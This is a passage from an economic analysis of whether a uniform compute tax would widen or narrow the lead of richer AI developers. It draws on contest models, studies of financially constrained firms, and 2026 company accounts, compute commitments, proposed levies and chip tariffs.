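Suppose that the prize is worth 5, α is 0.5, the firm earns nothing until it wins, and its rivals' combined rate of discovery and the interest rate add up to 1. By the paper's equations, the larger loan reduces the borrowing firm's rate of discovery by about 7 per cent if its rivals do not change their effort. The tax therefore favours the richer firm, even though investors have not become more pessimistic. In the basic Tullock contest, which had no fixed cost, a tax alone did not change the odds.

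To test the model, Schroth and Szalay used American drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999, matched with the accounts of listed companies. Patent records show only which firm won each race, so Schroth and Szalay used firms' earlier patents in the same field to infer which others were probably competing. They then estimated how the finances of all the likely contestants affected which one won.

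A firm was more likely to win if it had more cash, and less likely to win if its rivals had more. The same was true of total assets, which a firm can pledge to borrow more cheaply. Assets generally mattered more than cash, although by the late 1990s the two mattered about equally. An earlier version of the paper described the race as one between an incumbent and an entrant, which is closer to a race between an AI leader and a laggard. In that version, the incumbent's prospects improve as the entrant becomes shorter of cash.

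The results may overstate the effect of money. A company with a promising drug might raise cash before the race, in which case its cash would predict success without causing it. Schroth and Szalay partly address this by controlling for each firm's technological position and patent record, but these controls can't capture everything investors know. On the other hand, the sample contains only listed firms, which tend to have better access to finance than private ones, so the effect of cash could be larger in a wider sample. A drug patent also excludes rivals more completely than the release of a better AI model does.

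Even if money does cause success, a uniform tax would not necessarily help the richer firm. The tax favours the richer firm if the odds depend on cash relative to a fixed cost of competing, as in the model, but leaves the odds unchanged if they depend only on each firm's cash relative to its rivals', as in the Tullock contest. Schroth and Szalay's data show that richer firms win more often, but they contain no change in the cost of research that would distinguish between these two cases.

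### Why constrained firms respond more to some policies and less to others

In Sweden, constrained firms responded less than others, while in California and Britain they responded more. The difference has to do with how much of their own money firms needed to respond. A Swedish factory could reduce its emissions per krona only by spending money, often on new equipment. A Californian firm with spare capacity in another state could shift production there without a large investment. A British firm needed money to expand its research, but the policy supplied some of it.

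AI developers could respond to a compute tax by buying fewer chips, which costs nothing up front, or by paying engineers to make their software more efficient so that each chip does more. A shortage of cash forces a developer towards the first response and may prevent the second.

Suppose a developer can spend 0.11 per unit of compute to rewrite its software so that next year it needs 10 per cent less compute for the same work. At a compute price of 1, the rewrite saves 0.10 per unit, which is less than it costs. A 20 per cent tax raises the saving to 0.12, so, ignoring interest, the rewrite is now worthwhile for the leader.

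For the laggard in the Tullock contest, spending another 0.11 on compute this year is worth about 0.44, because its last unit of compute is worth four times its price. If it expects to have plenty of money next year, saving 0.12 then is not worth giving up that 0.44 now. If it expects to be just as short of cash, the saving is also worth four times as much, and it makes the same choice as the leader. Whether a constrained developer invests in efficiency therefore depends on whether its shortage is temporary and whether it can raise the money for the work.

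Chip counts would not show how such investments affect the lead. In the Tullock contest, the compute ratio is still 4 after the tax. If only the leader has made its software more efficient, its 3.33 units are equivalent to 3.70, and the ratio of useful compute is 4.4.

The British study comes closest to measuring the laggard's side of the compute ratio, because it estimates how spending on innovation responds to the cost of innovation. It suggests that assuming a fixed budget understates how far a constrained laggard would cut back. The Swedish study suggests that the laggard would also be slower to find ways around the tax. Both effects favour a richer leader, but neither study measured how the constrained firms' unconstrained rivals responded. If the leader's demand for compute is elastic enough, the ratio could still fall.

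### Who counts as constrained?

These conclusions all depend on identifying which firms are short of money. Researchers can't see the loans a firm failed to get or the profitable projects it gave up, so they use characteristics such as size, age and dividends. They reason that lenders know less about small and young firms, and that a firm in need of cash keeps its profits rather than paying them out.

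Each of these characteristics can affect a firm's response for other reasons. A small factory may have too little output to justify new equipment, even if it could borrow the money. A young firm may have newer machines that leave less room for improvement. A firm may pay no dividends because it has good uses for its profits. In Bartram and colleagues' sample, the constrained firms were also more indebted and less profitable than the others, and they did less research. Bartram and colleagues measured constraint before the policy began, so the policy could not have caused it, but the other differences between the groups remain.

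Stock-market listing has the same problem. Martinsson and colleagues treat listed firms as less constrained and find that they respond more to carbon prices. They also cite Shive and Forster, who found that independent private firms in the US emit less than similar listed ones and attribute this to pressure on listed firms for short-term profits. If listing changes managers' priorities as well as their access to money, comparing listed and private firms can't separate the two effects.

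Cash holdings are also an ambiguous measure of constraint. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues treat low cash holdings in an industry as a sign of constraint, but firms that expect trouble borrowing have good reason to save, so a large cash balance can also be a sign that outside finance is hard to get. Using an industry average also puts rich and poor firms in the same category if they make similar products.

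Most of these studies also divide firms at the median. This labels half of them constrained whether money is scarce or plentiful, and some firms will end up in the wrong half. Suppose that truly constrained firms have an elasticity of 1 and the rest have an elasticity of 2. If 30 per cent of the firms in each group belong in the other, the measured averages will be 1.3 and 1.7, a difference of 0.4 instead of 1. Random mistakes like these make financing look less important than it is. But if the measure used to divide firms partly reflects something else, such as the age of their equipment, it can also create a difference that has nothing to do with finance.

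These measures would work especially badly for AI developers. A study that used age would probably class Anthropic as constrained because it is young, despite the large loans financing its data centres. A large, old company might count as unconstrained even if its directors refused to give its AI lab more money. A better test would be whether a developer spends unexpected money, such as a tax refund or lawsuit proceeds, on more compute.

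## Company accounts and proposed levies: who would be short of cash in 2026

Company accounts show how much money a developer holds, how much it is losing and how much compute it has promised to buy, but not what it would do with unexpected money. In 2026 some developers that are behind have plenty of money, while OpenAI, which is near the front, depends heavily on its investors.

### Losses and cash

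In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the filing American companies make before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) found that, excluding banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash at the end of June. In November Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares, both before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

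The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC, all of which sell compute or parts for it. If sellers absorbed a compute tax, the tax would take money from some of the companies that finance Anthropic.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes this mainly to computing costs, but the operating loss, which already includes those costs, was only $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Mowshowitz explains that a similar loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year arose because Anthropic's rising share price increased the value of notes it had issued. Such a loss appears in the accounts but uses no cash, and Anthropic's cash flow in those six months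 was positive, at $3.9 billion.

Even the operating loss overstates the cash that Anthropic used, because it includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without these charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

OpenAI's losses are a better sign of how much money it needs. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue and had to cover the difference with savings or money from investors and lenders.

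Losses this large don't by themselves make OpenAI budget-constrained, because a company's finances can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* implies that Anthropic spent about $2.16 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, slightly more than OpenAI did in the third quarter of 2026. By June 2026, Anthropic had one of the largest cash reserves in the world.

The evidence on OpenAI's access to finance is mixed, but the company seems able to raise the outside money it depends on. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute was reducing demand for its shares in April 2026. Its revenue has since grown quickly, by almost 50 per cent in the third quarter alone. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone also plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for leading developers through 2028, and Epoch AI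 names OpenAI as one of the intended customers.

Anthropic's borrowing shows the value of access to finance. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. They lent $4.5 billion of this at 8.5 per cent interest, without a promise from Broadcom to cover losses. The interest rate on the largest part that Broadcom backed was 5.75 per cent.

A 10 per cent tax on the whole purchase would add $3.45 billion to the cost. Borrowing that amount at 8.5 per cent would cost about $0.29 billion a year in interest. A developer without such lenders would have to pay the full $3.45 billion upfront or buy fewer chips.

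### Where capability and wealth part

The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close enough in capability that their ranking can change within months. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. The three companies have very different amounts of money.

| Developer | Capability | Access to money |
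|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Among the leaders | Very large cash reserves |
| OpenAI | Among the leaders | Large losses, funded from outside |
| Google DeepMind | Among the leaders | Its parent's profits |
| Meta | Behind | Its parent's profits |
| SpaceXAI | Behind | Its parent's profits and recent share sale |
| MiniMax and Z.ai | Behind | Much smaller revenue and share sales |

Meta and SpaceXAI are the clearest examples of lagging developers with ample money. Meta made a profit of about $62 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it sold shares to the public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In October it announced its first profit as a public company. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Michael Parekh, 2026) attributes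 that profit to its AI business.

That profit doesn't show that SpaceX's own models make money, because SpaceX also rents compute to Anthropic. Rubio-Licht quotes Elon Musk saying that the cost of serving one of SpaceX's AI products is "unsustainably high relative to revenue". SpaceX could therefore have enough money to buy more compute for its models but decide that the compute wouldn't earn back its cost.

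The smaller Chinese developers are better examples of a poor laggard. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) raised roughly $1.2 billion between them by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, about 1 per cent of what Anthropic raised in November.

Revenue and share sales can still understate a small developer's resources. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. An outsider would have learned little from DeepSeek's own sales about how much compute it could afford.

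Despite having less money, these companies are not very far behind the leading developers. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, made by Z.ai, six to seven months behind. The leading developers have this lead with more than ten times as much compute.

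The Chinese developers may be short of chips as well as money, because American export controls limit what they can buy. An American tax would reach them only when they used taxed compute, for example by renting it from an American cloud company. If they trained their models on untaxed chips at home, the tax would reduce the American leaders' compute but not that of the Chinese developers.

### A 10 per cent tax on each developer

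Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 per cent of its revenue, up from 48 per cent in the second, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). A 10 per cent tax on that spending would come to $0.99 billion if Anthropic bought the same amount of compute and bore the whole tax.

The best figure for OpenAI's compute spending is annual. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. That averages $12.5 billion a quarter. OpenAI's revenue and adjusted loss imply total costs of $20.9 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, compute would make up about 60 per cent of the total, which is within Epoch AI's range for leading companies.

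Google, Meta and SpaceX don't separate their AI labs' compute costs in the same way, but Epoch AI's estimates of chip use at the end of 2025 allow a rough calculation. Google DeepMind used about 91 per cent as much compute as OpenAI, Meta's lab 57 per cent and SpaceXAI 35 per cent. The table assumes that these proportions held in 2026 and that each unit of compute cost every company the same. For Anthropic, this method gives $8.5 billion a quarter, about 14 per cent below the actual figure for the third quarter.

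MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did. Anthropic's total expenses that year were about $9.7 billion. If compute made up 62 per cent of them, the top of Epoch AI's range, the two Chinese companies spent less than $0.6 billion on compute.

| Developer | Compute cost per quarter | 10 per cent tax | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $9.9 billion | $0.99 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
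| OpenAI | $12.5 billion | $1.25 billion | Average for 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | $11.4 billion | $1.1 billion | Rough estimate from chip use |
| Meta | $7.1 billion | $0.7 billion | Rough estimate from chip use |
| SpaceXAI | $4.4 billion | $0.4 billion | Rough estimate from chip use |
| MiniMax and Z.ai together | Under $0.15 billion | Under $0.015 billion | Average for 2025 |

Anthropic's bill would be 5.8 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, but only 0.8 per cent of its cash at the end of June. The money it raised in November would cover almost 30 years of tax at that rate. OpenAI's bill would be 12.5 per cent of its revenue and would increase its adjusted operating loss by 11 per cent.

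The comparison with revenue slightly exaggerates the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's percentages. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, as Dina points out.

The tax would be small compared with Google's and Meta's profits. A year's tax would be less than 5 per cent of the roughly $100 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent, made in 2024, and less than 5 per cent of Meta's profit. SpaceXAI's quarterly bill would be about 0.6 per cent of what SpaceX raised in June.

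MiniMax and Z.ai would together owe less than $60 million a year, or up to 5 per cent of what they raised in January. Anthropic would owe about 3.4 per cent of what it raised in November each year. The gap is smaller than the difference in the companies' size suggests, though the Chinese companies' compute costs have probably grown since 2025. It matters more whether MiniMax and Z.ai could raise the extra money from investors, as Anthropic probably could.

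If any of the three leaders is budget-constrained, it is probably OpenAI, which spends 1.26 times as much on compute as Anthropic. Suppose that OpenAI's compute budget is fixed and Anthropic's isn't. Unlike in the running example, the developer with more compute is then the one short of money. If both pay the same price, OpenAI has 1.26 times as much compute as Anthropic before the tax. A 10 per cent tax reduces OpenAI's compute by 9 per cent. If Anthropic's elasticity is 2, it cuts its own compute by 17 per cent, and the ratio rises to 1.39. If Anthropic's elasticity is 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.20.

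Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceXAI each have enough money to pay the tax on any compute they find worthwhile. The tax's effect on the ratio of compute between Anthropic and Meta, or between Google and SpaceXAI, would therefore depend mainly on their elasticities rather than on a shortage of cash.

### Commitments that last until 2045

As of its amended 10 November filing, Anthropic had committed to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in the October version, which omitted some totals. Of the November figure, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic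 Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic owes much of this money however little compute its customers use, but those customers are freer to leave. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave at little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers that sign for several years and promise a minimum amount.

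A developer can't respond to a tax by cancelling compute it must pay for anyway. Suppose a 10 per cent tax applies in the running example, and the leader has an elasticity of 2 and signed contracts for all 4 of its units. It would like to cut its purchases to 3.31 units but keeps all 4. The laggard has a fixed budget and no contracts, so it immediately cuts its purchases from 1 unit to 0.91. The compute ratio rises from 4 to 4.4. Once the leader's contracts end and it cuts to 3.31 units, the ratio falls to 3.64. The same tax can therefore widen the lead in compute for several years and narrow it later.

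Contracts have less effect if they cover only part of the leader's compute. If the leader had signed for 3.5 units, it could cut the other 0.5 immediately, and the ratio would fall to 3.85. The leader might also be able to rent contracted units to someone else. It would then compare the value of using them with the rent it could earn, and might use fewer despite the contract.

Anthropic's compute costs in the third quarter were $9.9 billion, of which $5.0 billion was for compute under short-term commitments. This compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. With an elasticity of 2, Anthropic would want to cut about $1.7 billion worth of compute, and could do so by letting some short-term commitments lapse.

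Anthropic may have less room to cut spending in the following year. Its contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion in those 12 months, almost 80 per cent more than it would spend at its third-quarter pace. It could make the full 17 per cent cut only if it had planned to spend at least $86 billion before the tax. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) finds that spending is growing fast enough to reach around $100 billion. If growth slowed and planned spending were below $86 billion, the contracts would prevent some or all of the cut.

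The commitments could also make Anthropic short of cash later. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, the rest averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep compute at 58 per cent of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and its quarterly growth had slowed from 144 to 47 per cent.

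Suppose Anthropic's revenue and its costs other than compute both stayed at their third-quarter levels. Excluding non-cash charges for donations, it would have about $45 billion a year for compute and would have to pay the rest of its compute bill from savings. Its cash in June and the money it raised in November total almost $250 billion, which would last until late 2030 if payments were spread evenly after the first year. A 10 per cent tax on top of the contract prices would exhaust the money about six months sooner.

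This calculation leaves out new borrowing, which would give Anthropic more cash, and payments outside the stated total, which would leave it with less. It suggests that a moderate tax would matter little to Anthropic's finances unless its revenue stalled for years. The stalled revenue would then be a much larger problem than the tax, and Anthropic could become budget-constrained while still a leading developer.

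A smaller developer that has signed a long contract faces this problem sooner. If the laggard in the running example has promised to buy 1 unit and must pay the tax itself, it owes 1.10 from a budget of 1. It can't reduce its compute, so it has to cut 0.10 from other spending, such as salaries. The ratio of its compute to the leader's wouldn't change, but its research would still suffer.

### Levies on data centres, tokens and electricity

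The levies that American politicians have proposed or introduced don't tax compute uniformly. Senator Ron Wyden's excise is on data centres, a September 2026 bill concerns tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write), and Virginia's levy is on the electricity data centres use. Which developers would pay depends largely on what each levy taxes, whatever its rate.

A levy on data centres falls first on their owners, such as Google, Meta and SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent their compute, would pay only as much as their suppliers passed on. Exempting small data centres wouldn't necessarily help small developers. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company Fluidstack will supply Anthropic from five sites, each with between 168 and 430 megawatts of computing capacity. A threshold of 200 megawatts would exempt the smallest site, even though Anthropic is one of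 the richest developers in the world. A start-up renting a few chips in a data centre above the threshold would get no exemption.

A threshold based on each developer's total compute use would protect small developers better, but the tax would no longer be uniform. The threshold would favour small laggards and would not help a large developer that is short of money, as OpenAI might be. It would also require cloud companies to report who uses their chips.

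Taxing both chip purchases and compute rental would also put a heavier tax on developers that rent compute than on those that buy their own chips. Suppose chips make up 0.60 of the cost of a unit of compute, and the tax is 10 per cent each time. The cloud company's cost rises from 1 to 1.06. If it passes this on, a developer that rents the unit pays 1.06 plus 10 per cent, or about 1.17, while a developer that buys its own chips pays 1.06. To treat them equally, a government would have to refund the first tax when the cloud company rented the chips out, as countries with value-added taxes do for ordinary business purchases.

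A tax on tokens would fall mainly on serving customers. If it covered only tokens that developers sell, it would leave out training and internal research, the compute most closely tied to the race for more capable models. A developer could respond by moving chips from serving customers to research. But sales also fund research, so a laggard that depended on its own revenue could have a smaller research budget. Meta could replace the lost revenue with money from its other businesses.

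A fixed charge per token would fall hardest on cheap models. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens would be 1 per cent of the price of a model that sold for $10 per million, and 20 per cent for one that sold for 50 cents. That would hurt many developers behind the leaders, as well as their customers. ITIF's warning about smaller firms that adopt AI is therefore more relevant to a token tax than to a tax on developers' chips, although developers could pass either tax on to customers.

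Open-weight models also raise the question of who should pay. The developer doesn't process the tokens when someone else runs its model. If the cloud company running the model owed the tax, the tax would affect the developer only by reducing demand. If a business ran the model on its own computers and the tax covered only sales, nobody would owe anything.

A tax on data centres' electricity would cover computing for training, research and serving customers. Faivre and Cen's argument that the burden would roughly scale with a company's size holds best if every company gets the same amount of computation from each unit of electricity. Older chips generally use more electricity for the same computation, so a laggard that still relied on them would pay more tax for the same work. The tax would give it a reason to replace them, but it might not have the money.

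But electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt used all year costs about $0.7 billion. Anthropic's leased chips, which need a little over a gigawatt, cost $34.5 billion, or $6.9 billion a year over the five-year lease before interest. A 10 per cent tax on the electricity would add only about 1 per cent to the combined cost of chips and electricity. An electricity tax would have to more than double the price of electricity to raise as much as a 10 per cent tax on both.

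A tax in one state is also easier to avoid than a national one, because developers could build new data centres elsewhere. Existing sites can't move, so the tax would fall most heavily on whichever developers already used the most capacity in that state, regardless of their capability or cash.

### Chip tariffs and export fees

American levies on chips have mainly targeted sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling certain AI chips in China. In December President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could also sell its more powerful H200 chip there, in return for 25 per cent.

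The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which made these arrangements legally doubtful. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of the H200 and a few similar chips, which could pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to foreign customers. The tariff exempted chips for American data centres, start-ups and research, so both leading and lagging American developers could avoid it.

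Suppose the leader in the running example is American, the laggard is Chinese and short of cash, and the chip company passes on a 25 per cent charge in full. The laggard can then afford only 0.8 units. In the Tullock contest, the leader responds by buying 3.67 units at the old price, so the compute ratio rises from 4 to about 4.6, whereas a uniform tax would have left it at 4.

But the charge came with permission to buy chips that export controls had previously blocked. A Chinese developer that had money but couldn't get enough good chips might end up with more compute than before, even after paying 25 per cent extra. The looser controls would then shrink the American lead, and the charge would only limit how much it shrank.
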